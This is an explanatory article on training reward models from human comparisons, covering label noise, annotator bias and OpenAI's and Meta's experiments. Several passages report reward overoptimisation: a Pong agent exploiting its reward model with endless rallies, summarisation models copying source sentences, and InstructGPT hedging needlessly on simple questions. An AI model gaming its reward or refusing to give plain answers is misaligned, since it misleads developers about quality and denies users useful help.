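# Training reward models on human feedback: the quantity and quality of preference data

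## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what data quality means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but nobody has managed to write as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is warranted. They first ask people which of two answers is better, then train a reward model on those judgements. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number meant to predict human preference. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. The reward model replaces the people at this stage because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than anyone could pay people to make.

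Good judgements take time, and trained annotators in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) project spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair of answers. A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few careful judgements or many cheaper ones from hurried annotators, users clicking on the answer they like, or another AI model. Which is better depends on what errors the cheaper judgements contain and how those errors affect training. Following one judgement through the whole process is the easiest way to see this.

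### One comparison, from prompt to policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its predecessor to ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. Suppose one customer asks why the sky is blue, and a language model drafts two answers. One explains in two plain sentences that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. The other is longer and more confident, and claims that the sky reflects the sea. An annotator, a person paid to judge answers, picks the first. The prompt, the two answers and the label marking the better one make up one comparison, or preference pair.

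To save time, Ouyang and colleagues showed their annotators between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The annotators were about 40 contractors chosen with a screening test, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

The reward model starts as a copy of a language model, with the last layer, which predicts the next word, replaced by one that outputs a number. It scores each answer separately. If it gives the scattering answer 1.5 and the sea answer 0.5, and the annotator also preferred the scattering answer, training pushes the first score up a little further and the second down. Over many thousands of comparisons, the model learns patterns, such as that accurate answers tend to win and rambling ones tend to lose, and applies them to answers that nobody has labelled.

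In the last stage, the language model being trained, called the policy, receives a new prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. This stage needs no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts, using only the reward model to judge answers. Annotators preferred the outputs of a resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

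A simpler way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model generates N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This is an easy way to find out what kinds of answers a reward model would lead the language model to give, because it doesn't require training the language model.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a trained policy has moved from its starting point. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over the answers the trained policy writes. It is zero for an unchanged policy, and about 3 if the typical answer has become twenty times as probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log ratio from the reward, so a departure from the old behaviour increased the total only if it raised the score by more than the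 penalty.

They did so to limit overoptimisation, which is pushing a policy towards high reward-model scores until true quality stalls or falls. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its labelled data, and a policy optimised hard enough ends up producing answers that score highly for reasons other than quality. Measuring this with people is expensive, so some researchers simulate it with a large "gold" reward model. Its scores stand in for true human preference, and a smaller reward model learns from its labels.

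### Why people compare answers

Annotators can also write good answers for the model to imitate, as they did in an earlier stage of InstructGPT's training. But most people can spot a good answer more easily than they can write one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason why preference data work so well. The same is true in robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such choices, made in less than an hour. A person who could not operate the robot's joints could still see which clip looked more like a backflip.

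Annotators could also score each answer, but people do not use a scale consistently. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be sure that it is more accurate than another answer. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested whether training works better with comparisons, replacing the human rater with a program that had access to the true reward. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

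A comparison carries less information than a reliable score would. The label shows only which answer the annotator preferred, and both may be wrong. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from such pairs, provided the less bad answer wins. On many labelling forms, annotators also rate how strongly they prefer the winner, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training.

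### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Write r_w for the score of the answer that won the annotator's vote, r_l for the score of the loser, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the logistic function. The model's probability for the observed label is then σ(r_w − r_l), and training minimises

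loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

averaged over the comparisons. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of how often one beats the other. Since only the gap enters the formula, the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, and it can differ from one prompt to the next.

In the example the scores were 1.5 and 0.5, a gap of 1, so the reward model gives the scattering answer a σ(1), or 73%, chance of winning. If the annotator agrees, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chooses the sea answer by mistake, the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label changes the scores. A label that agrees with the scores widens the gap, with a slope of size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, while a label that contradicts them narrows it, with a slope of size 0.73, which is e¹, or about 2.7, times as large.

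| Score gap | Predicted chance that the better answer wins | Pull of a right label | Pull of a wrong label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |

One wrong label on an obvious pair can cancel the effect of twenty right ones. Right labels are usually more numerous, though, and the gap between the two answers' scores settles where the opposing effects balance. If annotators choose the better answer 90% of the time on some kind of pair, the gap settles at log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. If they choose it 70% of the time, it settles at about 0.85. Careless labels shrink the gap but don't change which answer scores higher, as long as the errors are random and there are enough labels to average them out. With few labels, the network can memorise the mistakes.

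People have some constant chance of clicking the wrong button however obvious the choice, but the plain formula predicts an error rate that falls towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With that allowance, a wrong label at a gap of 3 pulls with a force of about 0.44, less than half of the 0.95 in the table.

Training a reward model is harder in one respect than rating chess players, because a player faces many opponents, while a typical answer is compared with only one other answer, once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with a public chatbot arena in which 130 models had played more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 each. A single comparison is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer. The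 method works only because the network scores answers by their features, so a label on one pair informs the scores of all similar answers. An error associated with a feature, such as length, therefore spreads to every answer with that feature.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, and that the exact gaps between their scores don't matter. This is right for best-of-N, since any rescaling that keeps the order picks the same answer. It is less clearly right for policy training with a KL penalty, which weighs the score against how far the policy moves from its starting point. There, shrinking the gap between two answers makes the policy shift less toward the better one.

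Developers usually test a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, which is the share of comparisons held out of training in which the model scores the better answer higher. Random guessing between two answers would get 50%. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on labels from the annotators who had produced their training data, and 69.6% on labels from other annotators. The best-known public test of this kind is RewardBench, which pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt.

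### Nine careless annotators

Suppose that one answer in a pair really is better, and that each annotator picks it 70% of the time, independently of the others. If nine annotators vote, the chance that at least five of them are right is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9,k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of nine. This comes to about 90%, so the majority vote of nine careless annotators is about as accurate as one careful annotator who is right 90% of the time. Three annotators would reach 78%, five 84% and twenty-five 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result, his jury theorem, in 1785. If voters are independent and each does better than chance, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

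If errors were always like this, nine cheap labels would be the better buy whenever they cost less than one careful label. A developer might do better still by spreading the nine across different pairs, since the training averages over similar pairs anyway. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017), a study of crowd workers, gives theoretical and experimental support for labeling many examples once rather than a few repeatedly when examples are cheap, labels are expensive, and the workers' quality is above a threshold.

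If the nine annotators all choose the longer answer every time, and the longer answer is better in 70% of the pairs, each annotator is still right 70% of the time. But the majority is also right only 70% of the time, because all nine make the same mistake on the same pairs, and nine hundred annotators with the same bias would do no better.

The two groups of annotators would have very different agreement rates, meaning how often two judges pick the same answer in a comparison. Two independent annotators who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), while two who always pick the longer answer agree on all of them. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that labels are correct. A reward model trained on labels with independent errors scores better answers slightly higher. One trained on the shared preference scores longer answers much higher, and a policy trained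 on those scores will write long answers whether or not they are good.

Random label noise consists of independent errors that average out as data grows, while systematic bias consists of errors that lean the same way and do not average out. Sun and colleagues set out what the Bradley–Terry model assumes: each answer has a true value r, each annotator sees that value plus a personal bias b, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two answers is a random draw from a logistic distribution centred on zero. If all annotators share part of b, that difference is no longer centred on zero, and the shared part can't be distinguished from r using the labels. Training then recovers r plus the shared part, and more data only makes the estimate of this wrong quantity more precise.

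Real annotators fall somewhere between the two extremes. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that members of a jury or expert panel who have all heard the same evidence are not independent given the truth, because misleading evidence misleads them together. The same is true of annotators who read the same two answers, since a fluently written error can mislead all of them.

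According to a formula from survey statistics, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. A correlation of 0.1 makes nine judges worth five. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not have raised this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the nine were worth two independent judges, and their majority vote (92.7% correct) did worse than the best single judge (95.5%).

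For people, Kohli estimated that ten labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable and comes from the questions about sentences, so it applies only loosely to preference labelling. But the direction is what one would expect, and it matters for anyone who replaces people with AI labels (preference labels given by a language model), because nine AI judges may provide only as much information as two independent ones.

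The biases Lambert lists for preference data are length, formatting, flattery and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that annotators may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. According to Lambert, developers can detect and correct a preference for length or formatting fairly easily. Flattery is harder because it reflects a human tendency that no one thinks to mention in the labelling instructions.

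### When annotators disagree and nobody is wrong

Calculations of how often a majority is right assume that one of the two answers is better. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind all results of this kind. The assumption holds for factual questions such as the colour of the sky, but not obviously for whether a condolence letter should be short or warm.

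Disagreement of this second sort seems to be common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in human preference datasets into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as an underspecified task or the style of the response. This is evidence against the standard assumption that disagreement is simple noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Lapses of attention and unclear guidelines produce noise, which better instructions can reduce. When a task calls on annotators' own beliefs and experience, their disagreement is information that developers should record.

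A reward model with a single score cannot distinguish disagreement between annotators from labelling errors. Suppose 60% of annotators firmly prefer concise answers and 40% firmly prefer detailed ones. The Bradley–Terry score gap settles at log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4 in favour of concise answers. The gap would be the same if everyone preferred concise answers but misclicked 40% of the time. A policy trained on the score will lean towards concise answers in both cases, but in the first, 40% of readers want detailed ones. Asking the same annotators again could separate the two cases, since people repeat preferences more reliably than mistakes, though this requires a second label.

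Ouyang and colleagues reported that their annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses had one correct answer and all errors were independent, each annotator would be right about 84% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would match only about 84% of their labels. But some of the disagreement surely reflected differences in taste, and some of the agreement may have come from shared bias, so the 84% is only a rough illustration.

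### Pairs, prompts and the model's own answers

A reward model may learn little from a dataset even if every label is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal but nothing about subtle truthfulness. The pairs must also be informative, which means their labels must provide a distinction the reward model does not already get right.

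*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of pairs can matter. The experiment used a large language model as the judge and varied the method of selecting the two answers for each comparison. On RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, the untrained model scored 0.290. Training on randomly chosen pairs added 0.278, and training on pairs chosen by one of the deliberate selection rules added 0.318. The language models trained on the same data differed far more. Their average gain over four benchmarks was 0.046 with random pairs and 0.111 with the selected ones. Most of that came from two benchmarks, though, and on one test of instruction following the selected pairs left the model slightly worse than before training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did little to predict the larger gap or this decline.

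Prompts have to vary because a reward model can only generalise from what people have asked. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another and kept at most 200 from each user. Without such limits, a few heavy users can fill a dataset with near-copies of the same request, which makes its size a poor measure of the range of requests it covers.

The answers should also resemble those that the policy will write. On-policy data are comparisons between answers written by the model being trained or by a close relative of it. Lambert calls the need for them an important assumption of preference collection but concedes that it is not well documented. An early demonstration comes from Christiano and colleagues, who ran a version of their experiment in which all the comparisons came from the start of training, when the agents still played badly. In Pong, the resulting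 reward model sometimes led the agent to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The labels were correct, since a program with access to the true reward had supplied them, but they covered a kind of play that the agent had left behind. The agent overoptimised the reward model despite the perfect labels, and more labels of the same sort would not obviously have fixed the problem.

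### What counts as more data

The size of a preference dataset is ambiguous because a developer can increase it by adding prompts, answers to each prompt, or labels to each pair. More prompts widen the range of requests, more answers per prompt show finer differences between replies to the same request, and more labels per pair only reduce random error on that pair.

InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, with 6 to 36 comparisons each, produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, because each answer appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, memorising its training set and doing worse on new comparisons. They solved this by processing all comparisons from one prompt together. A dataset of a million pairs from 33,000 prompts is closer in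 content to 33,000 independent data points than to a million, so claims about "scaling" preference data are hard to compare without knowing whether the number of prompts or the number of comparisons grew.

How to divide a budget depends on what is scarce. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses datasets in which the preferred answer is the best of N candidates. It recommends a larger N when human labels are the scarce resource, so that more effort goes into each comparison. When labels are cheap, for instance because an AI judge gives them, a larger N brings diminishing returns, and the developer should keep N small and collect more comparisons. The recommendation for scarce labels is compatible with the advice to label many examples once, which also comes from a setting with expensive labels. Although the two are in some tension, a choice among several candidates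 can improve a comparison without anyone judging the same pair twice. "Fewer and better" can therefore refer to the answers being compared as much as to the people judging them.

### Where learned reward models remain in use

For some tasks developers no longer need a learned score. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on a piece of code, and the result can serve directly as the reward. Automatic checks can also produce preference data. Lambert describes pairs in which the chosen answer to a mathematics problem is correct and the rejected answer is incorrect. He also describes synthetic pairs, which developers generate in a way that tells them which answer is better without an annotator reading either. For example, a developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that condition.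 The developer records both poems as answers to the first prompt, with the first poem as the preferred one.

That leaves the learned reward model to judge what a program cannot check, such as tone, clarity, helpfulness in open conversation and the handling of risky requests. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), developers use the model's scores to select data for fine-tuning, to steer the policy during reinforcement learning, and to rank candidate answers before one reaches the user. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they depend on the same data and are affected by the same errors in it.

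Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models' preference data is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The public evidence on how much data a reward model needs, and how good the data must be, therefore comes from a few published experiments, several of them on models that are now years out of date.

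## OpenAI's summarisation experiments: what closer supervision of annotators changed

Overlapping teams at OpenAI ran two of the earliest of these experiments, training language models to summarise text on 60,000 human judgements in 2019 and about 65,000 in 2020. The 2019 models mostly copied sentences from the original, far more than the 2020 models did. Between the two projects, the researchers changed how they recruited, trained and monitored annotators. Comparing the projects is therefore a natural way to look for the effect of careful labelling, although much else changed as well.

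### Sixty thousand choices and a model that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Both the articles and the posts came with human-written summaries. On Reddit, users often end a long post with their own summary, marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read").

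The data-labelling company Scale AI supplied the annotators, who saw four outputs at a time and chose the best. They learned the task from a few lines of instructions and some examples that the researchers had labelled. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices using a four-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of choosing an output is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores.

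Five thousand choices by annotators were enough to train a model to continue text in a cheerful style. Annotators preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and a model trained on 20,000 choices did hardly any better. The summarisation models used up to 60,000 choices each. Annotators preferred their summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, although the models had copied 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries verbatim from the source. Compared with these models, annotators slightly preferred a program that only copied the first three sentences of the source.

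The model copied partly because copying is a safe way to be accurate. The researchers instructed annotators to mark down information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, while a model trained to imitate human-written summaries was accurate on 8 and 19. GPT-2 sometimes copied before any training, and because it was accurate when it did, training reinforced the copying.

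This does not explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the annotators had not been judging summaries by the standard the researchers intended. Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is quick, so an annotator who checks little else can work fast.

The agreement rates fit this explanation. Two people choosing at random among four summaries would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two annotators 46%, but a researcher and an annotator only 38%. (These rates come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the 46% as agreement between researchers and annotators, apparently by mistake.)

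If one summary in each set of four is the best and mistakes fall evenly on the other three, researchers who agree with each other 61% of the time would each find the best summary about 77% of the time. Annotators who agree with the researchers 38% of the time would find it about 44% of the time. If the annotators' mistakes were independent, two of them would agree on about 30% of posts, but they agreed on 46%. For cheerful continuations, where copying doesn't help, the same calculation predicts 35%, and the measured rate was 38%. The assumptions are crude and the samples small, but the annotators of Reddit summaries seem to have shared a systematic bias.

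Scale's quality checks may have missed the annotators' preference for copied sentences. The company mixed benchmark questions in with the real ones and dropped freelancers who did badly on them, but it took the correct answers to be those on which several of its trusted annotators agreed. If the trusted annotators also favoured copied sentences, Scale would have kept freelancers who shared that preference. Scale only occasionally compared labels with the researchers' own.

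Ziegler and colleagues gathered labels while the policy was training, so that annotators judged its latest summaries and the reward model could keep up. The resulting summaries won about 65% of comparisons with those produced by collecting all the labels beforehand. But the pace of collection made checking harder, because by the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. The researchers concluded that data quality had limited their results. More data had no consistent effect on how people judged the summaries. The Reddit model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 15,000 but lost to the one trained on 30,000. Some of this variation is surely noise, since each model was trained only once.

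### How the 2020 project supervised its annotators

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few annotators and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group.

The researchers recruited these annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough.

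According to OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the earlier annotators had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they lost no money by reading the full text before judging a summary.

Before seeing a post, annotators read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale.

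Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show annotators where they had differed from others. The researchers also labelled some comparisons themselves, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, and dismissed the weakest annotators. To check whether annotators' standards were drifting, they included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of an unchanged model in most batches. They found little change in the results.

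OpenAI collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model on all the data so far, so it didn't need instant answers from annotators. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours of annotators' time, or at least about two minutes per comparison.

On one subset, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Over the whole training set, annotators and researchers agreed about 73% of the time. Chance agreement is 50% with two options, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. But the 2020 annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the 2019 annotators fell far short of that.

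Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. The best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, reached about 70%, or about 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. The Reddit users had written their summaries quickly for other readers, so these were easier to beat than "human-written" might suggest.

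Even with close supervision of annotators, the reward model was still biased towards longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve existing summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it less than two-thirds of the time.

### More comparisons or a bigger model

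Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of more data by training reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, matching the gain from doubling the model size would take about three times as much data.

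Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 takes three doublings, so the 56,000 extra judgements gained a little over three points. One more point would have required nearly as many again. Later experiments with simulated annotators examined how fast such returns shrink.

Where several annotators had labelled the same comparison, taking the most common answer of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually paid for only one label per comparison, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

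When the researchers tried to improve the dataset by removing weak labels, the reward model generally became less accurate. Labels that annotators had given with low confidence improved the model less than confident ones, but they still improved it. Leaving out annotators who often disagreed with the researchers did not help either. One would expect these results if the remaining errors were mostly random, since even a noisy label would then carry some information. The results are weaker evidence about labels as poor as those of 2019, because these annotators had already passed the training and the worst had lost their jobs.

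### Why disagreement limits measured accuracy

When a reward model is tested against human labels, even a perfect model is marked wrong whenever an annotator disagrees with the majority. The highest score it could reach depends on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs.

Annotators in the 2020 project agreed with each other 68.6% of the time on pairs of summaries from the smaller imitation-trained model. If every pair were equally hard, a reward model that always picked the more popular summary would match an annotator's choice about 80.5% of the time (0.805² + 0.195² = 0.686), by the same reasoning that gave 84% for InstructGPT. But if annotators were unanimous on 37% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree 68.6% of the time, and the highest possible accuracy would also be 68.6%, because no model can beat chance on an even split.

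The larger reward model matched individual annotators on 70.8% of these pairs, slightly more often than they matched each other. This is possible because it learned from many people and doesn't have to repeat any one person's mistakes. The majority view of at least three annotators matched another annotator 74.4% of the time, so the ceiling on agreement was probably between 74% and 81%. That left the reward model room for about 4 to 10 points of measurable improvement. At 1.1 points per doubling of the data, gaining even 4 points would take roughly ten times as much data.

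The accuracy ceiling also depends on which summaries are compared. On pairs of summaries written by the best trained policy, annotators agreed only about 60% of the time, and the same reward model matched them 62% of the time. Its accuracy had fallen by more than eight percentage points, probably in large part because both summaries were now good and the choice was close. A reward model that scores 62% on close pairs can therefore be better than one that scores 75% on easy pairs.

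When annotators agree with each other, a reward model can predict their preferences more accurately, even if their judgements are wrong. If they all favour summaries that copy from the source text, a reward model that has learned to favour copying will score well.

### What the two projects cannot separate

The number of judgements was almost the same in both projects, so quantity is unlikely to explain why the 2020 summaries were better. Better labels may explain it, but the projects also differed in many other ways.

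| | 2019 project | 2020 project |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | GPT-3 style, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Start of reinforcement learning | Pretrained model | Model already trained on human-written summaries |
| Human judgements | Up to 60,000 choices among four | 64,832 choices between two |
| Collection | Continuous, during training | Large batches |
| Supervision | Mostly through Scale AI | Direct contact with researchers |
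| Summary length | Up to 75 tokens (words or parts of words) | Under 48 tokens |

The 2020 project started all its policies from a model that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries, and this alone could account for much of the fall in copying. Ziegler and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on a model trained this way. It copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit posts, although its labels came from the same annotation process.

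The best evidence that annotators judged differently in the two projects comes from a comparison that involved no trained model. In 2019, annotators preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In the 2020 project, extracts like these did poorly on Reddit posts. A larger language model can't explain this change, but filtering might explain part of it, because Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short summaries, which were often bad.

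On news articles, the 2020 annotators still preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summary. The researchers reviewed 143 of these judgements and found most of them reasonable. In the 20 cases where annotators favoured the copied sentences most strongly, 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The summaries were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. Some of the preference for copied sentences in 2019 may therefore have reflected poor human-written summaries rather than a lazy shortcut by annotators.

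The two projects are good evidence that annotators can share a bias and that close supervision can bring their judgements into line with the researchers', but they can't show how much of the improvement in the summaries came from closer supervision. A clean test would have kept the model fixed and had both groups of annotators label the same summaries, but OpenAI did not publish one.

### Screening annotators for a general assistant

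With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended this approach from summaries to almost any customer request, including sensitive ones. They therefore chose annotators partly for their ability to recognise harmful or upsetting text.

Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a cutoff of 6, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers treated the cutoffs as guidelines and made the final choice by judgement. They kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with everyone on it, which would have been difficult in the far larger commercial collection for Meta's Llama 2.

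A second group of annotators from the same suppliers, who had taken no screening test and provided no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators. Screening for agreement with the researchers evidently did not guarantee more agreement among the annotators, but the gap doesn't show that the screening failed, because the two groups may have judged different answers and agreement depends heavily on how close the answers are. The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group.

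Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that close supervision had trained the model partly on their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases. They told annotators to prioritise helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. They had also asked annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. More careful annotators would not have prevented this, and might have made it worse by following the instruction more closely.

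## Llama 2 and the market for human comparisons

A year after InstructGPT, Meta bought 1.4 million comparisons through annotation companies, about 22 times as many as OpenAI's summarisation project had collected. It used them to train the chat version of Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download, with up to 70 billion parameters.

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) explains why Meta put so much effort into comparisons. For the earlier stage of training, in which the model imitates written answers, Meta used 27,540 of its own examples instead of millions from other sources, because a smaller set of good examples gave better results. It then compared 180 of these with the trained model's answers and found that the model often wrote about as well as the annotators. Paying people to write more answers no longer seemed worthwhile, but people could still judge which of two answers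 was better.

### Fourteen weekly batches

Each annotator wrote a prompt and received two answers from two versions of the model with different randomness settings. The annotator had to pick one and grade the preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Touvron and colleagues asked for a choice between two answers, rather than a ranking of several, mainly to collect as many different prompts as possible.

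The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. The first contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, as Meta took on more annotators and they became faster. The last three batches made up 45% of the total. Annotators began with simple prompts and moved on to more complex ones.

Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, with different instructions for annotators, because the two can conflict. For example, a detailed guide to making a bomb is helpful to the person who asked for it but unsafe. In the safety data, both answers were unsafe in 35% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that people prefer safer answers.

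Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. During reinforcement learning, the policy received the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers.

### Accuracy on clear and close choices

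The reward models were much more accurate when annotators had a strong preference.

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Meta's helpfulness reward model had an overall accuracy of 63% on Meta's own comparisons, compared with 72% for InstructGPT's reward models. Much of the difference probably comes from how close in quality the answers in Meta's pairs were, since the same model reached 72.0% on comparisons from the AI company Anthropic and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries. GPT-4, which was not trained on Meta's data, chose the preferred answer in 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs.

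Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clear choices matters most for improving the policy. This is plausible early on, when the policy still gives many bad answers. But as Llama 2 improved, clear choices became rarer, and the share of pairs that annotators graded "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply. The reward model therefore had to compare more pairs of similar answers, where it was least accurate.

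The researchers trained reward models of several sizes on the growing collection to see whether more data still helped. Larger models and more data generally gave higher accuracy, and the researchers concluded that accuracy had not levelled off by the end. Returns could still have been diminishing steeply. The full collection was 255 times the size of the first batch, or about eight doublings. If accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points per doubling, as in OpenAI's summarisation experiments, one more point would have taken about 1.2 million further comparisons.

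The trend may also overstate the value of quantity. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 test examples from every batch. If they measured the trend on all of these examples together, a reward model trained only on the early batches was at a disadvantage on answers from later versions of Llama 2. Adding later batches gave it both more comparisons and more recent ones, so we can't separate the two effects in the trend.

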